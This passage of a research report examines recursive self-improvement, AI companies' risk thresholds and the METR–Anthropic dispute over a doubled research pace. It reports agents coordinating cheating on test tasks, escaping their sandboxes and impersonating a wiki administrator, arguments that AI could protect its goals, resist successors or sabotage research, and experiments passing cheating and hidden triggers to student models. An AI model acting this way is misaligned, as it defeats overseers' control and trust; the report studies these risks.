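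Patel expects automated research to produce about six years' worth of progress, as much as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, in a single year. Part of that earlier progress came from more computing power. If half of it did, and the supply of chips stayed fixed, software would have to improve about 12 times as fast as before. That is possible if experiments limit the speed-up to 30 times, but not if they limit it to 3. The forecast could therefore come true without a self-sustaining explosion. It depends more on σ, which nobody has measured well, than on the sign of λ − β.

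Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagree on much the same point. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a software-only singularity a 10–20% chance within three years, because he does not think the evidence shows that the loop would run for many orders of magnitude on fixed chips and data. Patel reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027 alone, while Erdil's median for full automation, in the broader sense, is 2040. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half.

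Opinion has moved since August 2025, when a survey found that experts saw a 20% chance, and forecasters with strong track records an 8% chance, that growth in effective computing (chips multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. METR's later estimate of a doubling at Anthropic uses a different measure, but it makes the 8% forecast look too cautious.

### The test applied to the four processes

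The growth model requires a lasting stock of improvements and research labour that grows with it. Answer revision has neither, because its results, in the words of Chen and colleagues, "evaporate when the episode ends", and the same model does the revising in every round. When GPT-5.5 revised abstracts, each round of edits was about 40% as large as the one before, so even endless revision would change the text only about 1.67 times as much as the first round did (1/(1 − 0.4)). This limit arises because the reviser runs out of things it would change, not because ideas get harder to find. Whether a model keeps improving its essay after three rounds is therefore not evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

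Self-generated training data fits a little better, because the retrained model writes the next round's data. But the model is getting better at solving problems, while people still design the training. The gains also shrink from round to round, as in *R-Zero*, where most of the improvement came in the first round. Test scores don't give a value for *r*, though, since a point may be harder to gain at 54% than at 49%. The information-theoretic limits also apply most directly to self-generated data, at least when the model writes both the questions and the answers.

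For self-modification, the equivalent of L rising with S is better agents making better edits. There is no sign of this in the logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Hyperagents carried some skill at making edits from one task to another, but most of the advantage disappeared over a longer run.

Both quantities have clear counterparts only in automated AI research. L is the number of AI researchers a company can run, plus whatever people still contribute, and S determines how many AI researchers fit on its chips. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is a small gain in S. Even if AI did all the research and λ − β were 0.2, a 1% rise in S would speed up later research by only 0.2%. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to build up from many such gains, and it would be hard to detect from outside while companies are also adding chips and staff.

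## Which assumptions about goals, control and warning still apply

Faster progress is not dangerous in itself. The original argument became a warning because it also rested on the assumptions that one machine would collect the gains, that no person would approve the steps, that the machine would keep its own goals throughout, and that people would have little time to react. These assumptions need checking again because the clearest acceleration so far has come from a company whose models help to build other models.

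### Whose self improves

The word "self" clearly applied to Yudkowsky's seed AI, because the program that made a change was also the program that ran afterwards. When Claude writes code for building a later Claude, the older model does not benefit, and its weights do not change.

In November 2026, Salvaggio asked what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. In his view, where people draw the boundary around a system affects what they can conclude about it. Every loop needs something that generates a signal of what counts as better, and something that can change that signal. If the boundary encloses only the model, much of this lies outside it, in tests people wrote and directions they chose. He argues that adding agents doesn't solve the problem, because they are all instances of the same trained model and tend to converge on the same tasks. He compares a fully enclosed loop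 to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker.

As evidence he cites an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The agents had to design a study, run it and evaluate the results, and the papers' human authors graded their work. The agents built the necessary software but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. This shows that those agents could not direct research alone, but agents can sometimes change course. A-Evolve-Training, for example, stopped relying on a misleading score, though with help from rules that people had written.

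The usual reply is that only the feedback matters. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) defines the phrase as an AI system creating "another, better AI system", which creates a better one in turn. This definition doesn't require the systems to share weights, memories or a name. Chen and colleagues likewise write that in automated research, improvement compounds "across systems, not within one".

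This reply works for questions about speed, because the growth model includes the number of AI researchers but not which AI model they are. In the original argument, though, the fact that the system was improving itself also meant that no one else got the gains and that its goals carried over from one version to the next. Feedback alone doesn't guarantee either of these.

If the "self" that improves is the company, the gains do stay in one place. Anthropic keeps its code, data and record of failed experiments when it replaces a model. It also redacted much of METR's evidence on the grounds that the material could help other developers, which suggests that improvements can spread between developers and that a company can slow that spread. But companies have always used their own products to improve themselves, and a company has no single goal built into it. Its staff can object, leave or change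 its course.

If the self is the line of models, it is harder to say what makes the line continuous. Chen and colleagues say their classification cannot record that one continuously developing system made a series of changes, and they leave this as an open problem. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) suggests that for some purposes it would be better to distinguish advanced software agents by their final goals, because they might copy themselves, swap memories and download skills. By that standard, a successor with the old goals continues the same self even if its weights are new, and light retraining that changes the goals produces a different self.

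### Why a system might protect its goals

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrates his case for goal protection with an agent that loves books. If it acquired the goal of burning them, it would work against what it had wanted before. A capable system would therefore study itself before making changes and state its goals explicitly so that later versions could preserve them.

Bostrom uses the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's tendency to keep its final goals unchanged, and considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival. For a program that can copy itself, the end of one copy matters little if another with the same goals keeps running. The argument covers only final goals, so a system whose final goal is to cure a disease will still readily give up one drug for another.

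Both authors allow exceptions. A system might add a desire for revenge to its goals and let rivals see it, because a threat it wants to carry out deters better than a bluff. It might delete a part of its goals that takes up a lot of storage and almost never matters. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as to be motivated by compassion. These cases are unusual enough that the general argument still holds.

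A more serious problem is that the argument assumes a system has final goals, knows them, and can predict how a change would affect them. Even if a language model has goals, it has no explicit statement of them to copy into a successor.

Current agents show some of the behaviour that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which more than 1,200 OpenAI agents had received test tasks with no legitimate solution. The agents set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate cheating, and hundreds broke out of their closed-off environment. They also worked to get better internet access because it might be generally useful. Some gave up their own environments to pass data to others, which fits Bostrom's point that the survival of a particular copy need not matter. But these actions all served tasks that people had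 set, and they don't show that the agents would preserve a goal through a change to their own weights.

### Why an AI might not want a successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) accepts the argument that powerful AI could threaten people and argues that it could threaten other AI systems for the same reasons. He uses words such as "fear" metaphorically, meaning only that a system acts as if it were afraid. He imagines a system, AI1, that makes paperclips and could build a more capable system, AI2.

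1. *A different goal.* AI1 tells AI2 to collect steel. AI2 starts to take apart the hardware that AI1 runs on.
2. *A copied goal.* AI1 gives AI2 its own goal of making paperclips. If each system gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, AI1 has created a stronger competitor for the same metal.
3. *A shared goal.* The same piece of code scores both systems. This can still fail, because training may teach a system to value something that merely goes along with a high score. AI1 made its clips by bending metal and came to value bending. AI2 finds that casting is quicker and comes to value casting. AI2 makes more clips, but to AI1 it is wasting metal.

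Salib supports the last step with an experiment. An AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and during training there were always more chests than keys. When researchers put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

The same problem arises if AI1 retrains itself, because the retrained system may value something else. Whether an AI would hold back therefore depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: recognising the risk, improving AI, and aligning what they build. Salib expects them to recognise the risk first, since most people can follow the argument. He expects them to solve alignment last, since there seem to be many more ways to build a powerful system than a safe one. In that case, AI would reach roughly human level and stop improving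 itself until it had solved alignment. It would also be good news if alignment were easier than improving AI, because people can already improve AI and so should solve alignment soon.

Salib predicted a plateau at about human level, "at least if AIs have their way". The order of developments looks about right so far. In 2024, GPT-4 could explain the risk but was not yet good at machine-learning research. Models now do a growing share of that research, and no one has a reliable method of alignment. Progress has sped up instead of levelling off, but this doesn't refute Salib, because people at the companies decide whether to build the next model. He adds in a note that people might improve AI using AI tools that have no model of their own goals. He considers such tools a serious danger, but they are not self-improving in his sense and his argument doesn't cover them.

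Others still expect AI systems to choose self-improvement. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs which can improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any aim. A system could also improve with little risk to its goals by running the same weights on more chips, or by replacing a routine with a faster one that gives identical outputs. Salib grants that better hardware is less risky, but expects it to require large physical projects, such as a chip factory, that people might notice. Renting existing servers would be much less visible.

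Companies could also select systems that are willing to build a successor. Even if nine out of ten capable systems refused, a company could use the tenth or try to train the refusal out of the others.

By Salib's argument, AI systems that feared their successors might also try to stop people from building them, by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results to mislead researchers. Salib suggests that AI might save people from themselves this way. But a company whose models secretly sabotaged its research would already have lost control of them, whatever their reasons. Anthropic mentions the gentler possibility that its models might be wise enough to halt development if they could not solve alignment.

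### How flaws can pass on without a motive

A successor can also inherit a trait that no system tried to preserve. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They delete anything in its output that isn't a number, then train a "student" model on the lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names owls more often than before, although the word never appeared in that training data.

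The effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. The teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change in a way that includes the preference for owls. Under certain conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights partly in the same direction as that change.

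Researchers have since disagreed about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% afterwards, when tested with the same standing prompt used in training. With no standing prompt, the trained student mentioned them in 12.9%. With a much larger add-on, the rate fell to about 10%, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

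*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer after training all the weights of a small model, so transfer doesn't require LoRA. It also compared many pairs of small models, using models trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers as controls.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
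| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models happens but is usually weak. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between Qwen and another model family, OLMo. A Qwen student whose OLMo teacher had a preference for cats named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

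In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred more worrying traits than a fondness for owls. They steered a teacher to cheat at a chess game that it could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The teacher tried to cheat in every game. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences tried in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without that training. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French only if the prompt contained a woman's name. The student learned part of this rule from numbers alone. It answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a female name and none with a male name, so a safety test that used only male names would have missed the behaviour.

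The chess student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time). These probabilities carry more information than the numbers themselves. A company copying its own model has access to them, but an outsider who collects the model's answers may not. Traits can also change as they pass from teacher to student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which studied colour preferences, students often picked up a preference related to the teacher's instead of the same one, so a test for the original trait could miss the new one.

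These conditions are common in AI development. *STaR* restarts from the same original weights each round, and companies often run several training stages on one base model. A model trained from scratch is at less risk because it starts from different weights. Removing suspicious words from the data gives little protection in either case.

But imperfect copying should make a trait fade. If each later student inherited the tendency to cheat in the same proportion, the rate would fall from 58% to 34% and then to 20%. A flaw would grow over the generations, as Anthropic fears, only if something favoured it, such as an evaluator that gives cheating high scores. The flaw would then spread because training rewarded it, even if no model had the goal of preserving it.

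### When review cannot keep up

Omohundro thought that people could not prevent a capable system from improving itself. If they denied it access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to changing itself, it might build another program to make the changes. The objection is that people own the servers, decide what runs on them and, in nearly all the research that Chen and colleagues surveyed, still audit the results. The strength of that objection depends on how much those people see.

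In answer revision, people usually see only the finished answer, not the drafts. With self-generated training data, a program accepts or rejects thousands of examples, and people judge the resulting model. With self-modification, people may monitor the changes without approving each one, as they did for the Darwin Gödel Machine. In automated AI research, people may review code, results or only the finished model.

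At Anthropic, human review has not kept pace with the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer. The rest of the software industry is under similar pressure. Developers made about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026 developers were making 275 million a week, enough to pass the 2025 total in four weeks.

A company in this position can slow down, check a sample of the changes, or have a model check them. Suppose its reviewers can read one change in eight, chosen at random. If a fault appears in 20 changes, they have a 93% chance of reading at least one of them (1 − 0.875²⁰). If it appears in only one, the chance is 12.5%. Sampling is therefore useful for finding common faults but will probably miss a single dangerous change, and reviewers may overlook a fault even in a change they read.

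Anthropic has a copy of Claude read every proposed code change before it merges. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, since people had missed those bugs. But if the amount of code grew eightfold and such bugs stayed equally common, catching a third of them would still leave more than five times as many as before. A reviewer built from the same model that wrote the code may also share its blind spots, as in self-confirming training loops.

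People may go on approving changes they no longer understand. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A rule that requires human approval could therefore be satisfied without anyone checking the changes closely.

Developers have their own reasons to keep some outside check. Chen and colleagues call the shift to external tests in answer revision "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability". But most of those tests are programs, which can replace human approval as easily as they can support it.

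### Who gets the warning

A sudden, secret jump in AI capability now looks less likely than it did when Yudkowsky imagined one program rewriting itself. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, a long time and a staff who can see what is happening. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic happened over about a year, which leaves some time to react.

That time is of little use to people who don't know what is happening. Anthropic points out that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use general-purpose equipment. If companies agreed to pause, any one of them could gain the lead by secretly continuing. Outsiders would first need to detect such a run, then do the harder job of verifying that everyone else had stopped.

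Companies can also withhold news of things that have already gone wrong. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on their tasks. On 26 May 2026 they began to impersonate one of its administrators, using an account name that replaced a Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. The incident became public in early September. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI had apparently known about it for many months.

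Faster progress makes any such delay matter more. If the pace has doubled, outsiders who learn about a model six months late have missed what used to be a year of progress. Automation may also make secrets easier to keep, because a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who could reveal them. Even insiders may not know enough, since Anthropic concedes that it may be impossible to build and verify the tools needed to tell whether alignment is improving or deteriorating from one generation to the next.

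Some forms of self-modification need neither a large data centre nor many staff. For example, an agent can rewrite its harness in minutes on rented computers. The effects have been limited so far, but little about the process would alert an outsider.

### The seven assumptions and the four processes

The table shows whether each of the seven assumptions holds for the processes as they work now. "Partly holds" means an assumption is true of only some systems or true only to a limited degree.

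| Assumption | Answer revision | Self-generated training data | Self-modification | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One system improves itself | **Fails:** only the answer improves | **Partly holds:** the data may train the same model or a successor | **Holds:** the system keeps its own changes | **Partly holds:** gains collect in a company, across many models |
| 2. Gains reach the ability to improve | **Fails:** the reviser stays the same | **Partly holds:** the model writes better data, but people design the training | **Partly holds:** some editing skill carries over to new tasks | **Partly holds:** AI speeds up research, but people mostly choose its direction |
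| 3. Returns do not shrink quickly | **Fails:** edits soon become trivial | **Fails:** gains usually shrink after a few rounds | **Unknown:** few experiments have run for long | **Unknown:** estimates fall on both sides of the threshold |
| 4. Software alone is enough | **Holds:** revision needs no new chips | **Partly holds:** rounds run on existing chips, but larger models need more | **Partly holds:** true of harness edits, less so of new architectures | **Unknown:** it depends on how far thought can replace experiments |
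| 5. No person approves the steps | **Holds:** the user sees only the result | **Partly holds:** programs select the data, people judge the model | **Partly holds:** people usually monitor, but closed loops are easy to build | **Partly holds:** people approve releases but can't read everything |
| 6. The system pursues and preserves goals | **Fails:** the system doesn't change, so it has nothing to protect | **Unknown:** traits can persist without any such motive | **Unknown:** tests measure performance, not whether goals survive | **Partly holds:** agents pursue set tasks, but successors may have other goals |
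| 7. There is little warning | **Fails:** no hidden gains build up | **Partly holds:** training takes time, but flaws can escape tests | **Partly holds:** progress is slow, but few people need to know | **Partly holds:** insiders get more warning than outsiders |

Adding up a process's cells would not show how dangerous it is. Answer revision meets the fourth and fifth assumptions better than the other three processes do, but it is the least dangerous because it leaves the system unchanged. Removing human approval matters much more when a change persists and affects the next change.

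The first assumption holds only for self-modification, and even there the agent's boundary is uncertain. An agent may control its harness but run on another company's model. If that company replaces the model, the agent's ability could suddenly rise or fall without any edits by the agent.

The "unknown" for goals under self-generated data is not reassuring either. In the original argument, a system preserves its goals deliberately, so developers would look for signs that it resists change. A student model that picked up its teacher's tendency to cheat would show no such signs. Developers would have to test the student's behaviour directly, including under conditions that seem unrelated to cheating.

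The original argument is also mainly about a single mind, while the recent incidents involved many agents working together. Testing one agent alone may not reveal what a thousand agents do when they can share files. If several companies use the same model to write and review their code, one blind spot in that model could affect all of them at once, even if no agent is pursuing a goal of its own.

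AI systems can also be dangerous when they obey, because the danger can come from the people instructing them. Anthropic's essay describes a future in which people still set the direction of research and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. It warns that the same productivity could serve authoritarian surveillance, or manipulation tailored to each individual. In that future, people approve the important steps and the AI systems pursue only the goals people give them, so the fifth and sixth assumptions both fail.

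## How AI companies' risk thresholds define it

AI companies check their models against thresholds in their published safety policies, not against the seven assumptions. A threshold is a level of ability or speed at which a company promises stronger safeguards or a closer look. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written one for AI that develops AI. Staff have to be able to check whether a threshold has been reached, so it commits a company to a meaning of "recursive self-improvement" more firmly than an essay or an interview does.

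### Anthropic: replacing researchers or doubling the pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated research. One is substitution, which means that Anthropic's models could do the work of all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. This criterion measures what the models are able to do, so Anthropic could meet it while people are still doing the work.

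The other is what the policy calls "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts.

1. *Pace.* Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the old rate. The new rate has to be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest progress it saw without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. *Cause.* Automated research or engineering plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
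3. *Direction.* If the trend continues, progress seems likely to speed up further.

A footnote explains that if computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9, a doubled year packs two such years into one, for a factor of 81. Doubling progress in this sense would take much more than doubling the researchers' output, which fits Cotra's estimate that they would have to work about ten times as fast.

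The third part requires a forecast, since a pace can double once and then stay there.

In July Anthropic also settled how its acceleration test applies to a case that had come up in discussion. Suppose good ideas become so scarce that people alone would progress at half the old pace, and AI restores the old pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but the test is not met because progress is no faster than before. A company could therefore come to depend heavily on AI for its research without meeting the test.

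Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for AI research. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and clarified the language about doubling in April 2026 after readers said it was unclear. In the July changelog, Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and says its purpose is to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". A month earlier, in an Anthropic essay, Favaro and Clark had reserved "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. A doubled pace does not require that autonomy, since people may still direct all of the research. Anthropic still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

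Autonomy and goals come up elsewhere in the policy. Anthropic's risk reports must cover any internal model the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A separate threshold covers misaligned systems that could manipulate their successors' training or the evidence about their own safety.

Under the policy, a model that crosses the research threshold is "highly capable", and Anthropic must get at least one full external review of any risk report on the model that has important redactions. Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself stop development. Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations: when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, and when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match.

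### OpenAI: from a fivefold speed-up to checks at each stage

OpenAI used to define recursive self-improvement outright. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reached "High" if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reached "Critical" if it could improve itself recursively, which the framework equated with fully automated AI research. Evidence for "Critical" could be either an agent that outperformed human research scientists or generational model improvements that took a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

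The example in OpenAI's framework was a step that shrank to four weeks, so it must have originally taken about 20 weeks. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, the same step would take between ten and eleven weeks, which is close to Anthropic's threshold and far from OpenAI's.

OpenAI has since moved on from its 2025 approach. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way after the model Astra came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. The threshold concerned the skill of finding and exploiting unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

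The newer rules apply throughout a model's development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, calls for written safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release in turn. A rule about training runs can cover self-generated training data even when the data don't speed anything up, but it doesn't cover an agent that rewrites its own harness, because that involves no training run. Monitoring has to catch such rewrites.

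On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each successive threshold that their safeguards were adequate, and the first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. One suggested measure of capability is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which applies whether people or other AI systems did the research behind the model. OpenAI left the exact threshold open.

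### Google DeepMind: automation and acceleration

Google DeepMind sets separate thresholds for a model's skill and for the speed of AI progress. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. It reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past, though the framework gives no figure for this. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached. In October 2026, FutureSearch estimated about a 31% chance of a reported crossing of a threshold before the end of 2027.

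| Threshold | What it measures | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Skill | Research that AI speeds up but can't do alone |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Speed-up | Self-modification that leaves the overall pace unchanged |
| OpenAI, Critical level (2025) | Skill or speed-up | A doubled or tripled pace with people still in charge |
| OpenAI, November 2026 proposal | Skill, and how well people can monitor it | Automated AI research that has not yet produced a stronger model |
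| Google DeepMind, automation | Skill | Research that AI speeds up but can't do alone |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed-up | Self-modification that leaves the overall pace unchanged |

The Anthropic and Google DeepMind thresholds, like OpenAI's from 2025, concern automated AI research. They do not cover a model revising its own answers, which is reasonable because the improvement does not last beyond the task. Self-generated training data can speed up progress, but under Anthropic's policy the gain counts only if automated research or engineering helped produce it, so a method that people designed would not qualify, however well it worked.

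None of these thresholds measures autonomy in the fifth assumption's sense, which concerns who approves each change. A company could cross Anthropic's threshold even if its staff approved every step, while an agent that rewrote its own harness with nobody watching would probably not cross any of the thresholds.

### The dispute over a factor of two

Outsiders have examined Anthropic's threshold more closely than any other company's. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

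Apart from the flaws in the staff survey, METR objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, such as its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research.

Anthropic published its next report in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company now saw signs of acceleration in automated research. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace, a statement also reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the speedup was just under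 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

In its November review, METR disputed how Anthropic had presented this. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", because one leading indicator was 1.97. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

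No available method can measure progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 times the old pace from 2 times. At 1.97, a year brings 719 days' worth of progress, compared with 730 at 2. In the policy's example, models would gain a factor of about 76 instead of 81.

The choice of baseline can matter more. Suppose an index of capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year on average, and by 12 a year in its fastest period without much help from AI. If it now rises by 20 a year, the pace is double the average but only 1.67 times that of the fastest period. The policy requires the pace to be double both, so this increase would not meet the threshold.

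In early November Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said with some uncertainty that the model had not met it. The next day a second amendment said the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the second amendment is about where the research is heading.

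| Question | Answer | Is the threshold met? |
|---|---|---|
| Had the observed pace doubled by July? | Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2 | No |
| Could it have doubled, given the uncertainty? | METR thought this plausible | Possibly |
| Did Mythos 5.2 meet the threshold? | Anthropic thought not, but was unsure | Probably not |
| Did Anthropic expect to meet it? | Yes, by 10 November | Yes |

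Most of the disagreement was about which question to ask, rather than about the evidence. Some new evidence arrived between August and November, including results from newer models, but METR got its figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's own August numbers, and the system card and the second amendment were only a day apart. Cotra, writing on 6 November, thought the pace METR observed was enough to show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, without a forecast.

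"Expect" is harder to apply than "observe" because the policy does not say how soon the doubling must come or how confident the company must be. In June, Clark had put a 60% chance on an AI autonomously designing its successor by the end of 2028. If an expectation two and a half years ahead is enough, Anthropic could have declared the threshold met that summer. If the doubling has to be a few months away, November is a reasonable date. Still, there is a good reason to include expectations, because waiting for several months of data on a doubled pace would be too late for an early warning.

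Neither METR nor Anthropic treated crossing a threshold as proof that the current models were dangerous. Outsiders can check the wording of their dispute more easily than the numbers because of redactions in METR's assessment. More generally, *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing evidence is too weak to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that nearly all of it comes from companies' patchy, voluntary disclosures.

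### Does loose use distort the assessments?

The LessWrong post *recursive self improvement is three different things* calls the phrase "load-bearing ambiguous" because people apply it to processes that differ in speed, bottlenecks and how easy they are to observe. It argues that treating these processes as one produces confused ideas about risk.

Some coverage does inflate routine automation. Scribner's article for Axios said that OpenAI and Anthropic were coming close to recursive self-improvement, despite a definition that ruled out human guidance. Its evidence included an OpenAI employee's account of AI systems running experiments under human direction. News reports also renamed Anthropic's threshold. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) called it the company's "RSI threshold". A reader who knew the June definition might therefore think that Claude was about to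 build its successor alone, an interpretation that Anthropic's changelog had encouraged.

Measuring today's systems against an extreme form of self-improvement makes it easy to commit the opposite error and overlook a smaller acceleration that has already happened. *RSI Is the New AGI* judged recursive self-improvement to be distant, because breakthroughs still separate coding agents from systems that manage their own improvement, and urged developers to advance the technology as quickly as possible. That judgment may be right about a fully closed loop, but five months later METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI, with people still in charge. In *Hyster-AI*, Higgins (2026) called the fear of self-improving AI a panic without a basis in reality, although he granted that an AI improving itself at an exponential rate would be concerning on its face.

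No study appears to measure how often the phrase "recursive self-improvement" changes anyone's assessment of risk. Such a study would be easy to design. Researchers could give several groups of assessors the same evidence under different names, such as "recursive self-improvement" and "AI-assisted research", and compare their ratings. Until someone does this, the claim that the phrase distorts risk assessments rests on examples of confused writing, which don't show that the confusion changed companies' decisions.

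The dispute over a factor of two suggests that loose use of "recursive self-improvement" has a limited effect inside the companies. Anthropic and METR both meant automated AI research, and their estimates were close. They disagreed about rounding and presentation, and probably would have even if nobody had used the phrase. METR's objection in May is better evidence that the phrase misleads people, because those who consider only full automation can miss a large speed-up on the way. But METR criticised the reasoning without blaming the term. Forecasts can also be wrong without loose wording. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz.

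Critics also see a commercial motive. Salvaggio calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom, and notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the analyst Michael Spencer as saying that the latest very large seed investments went to start-ups working on self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop" the core business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also thinks the document plays down the danger. If he is right, Anthropic promised investors speed and said little about catastrophe, rather than using fear as advertising.

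The companies present their statements as warnings. Brinsa recounts that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and named AI that builds the next AI as his first concern. OpenAI says that pausing training hurt its competitive position. These points don't rule out a commercial motive, but the motive explains less than it seems to. Anthropic reported less than 2, though it might have rounded 1.97 up if it had wanted to impress investors. It also announced that it had crossed the threshold, about a week before its shares were due to start trading, when a company avoiding extra scrutiny might have stayed below. Since a commercial motive could explain either a higher or a lower figure, it is a poor guide to whether the estimate is right.

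### Separating routine development from self-improvement

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is trying to work out where routine development ends. In August 2026, it started a project on the subject with the Future of Life Institute and an $875,000 grant. The institute's announcement, *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), says there is no agreement on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

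The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement in two parts. An AI system must become able to improve its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it meaningfully more capable, and it must then use the improved version to make further improvements. A coding agent that helps engineers fix a payment system meets neither part. Hyperagents come closer, because they rewrote their own method of making changes and then used the new method. The definition covers Claude helping to build a later Claude only if the successor counts as an improved version of the same system.

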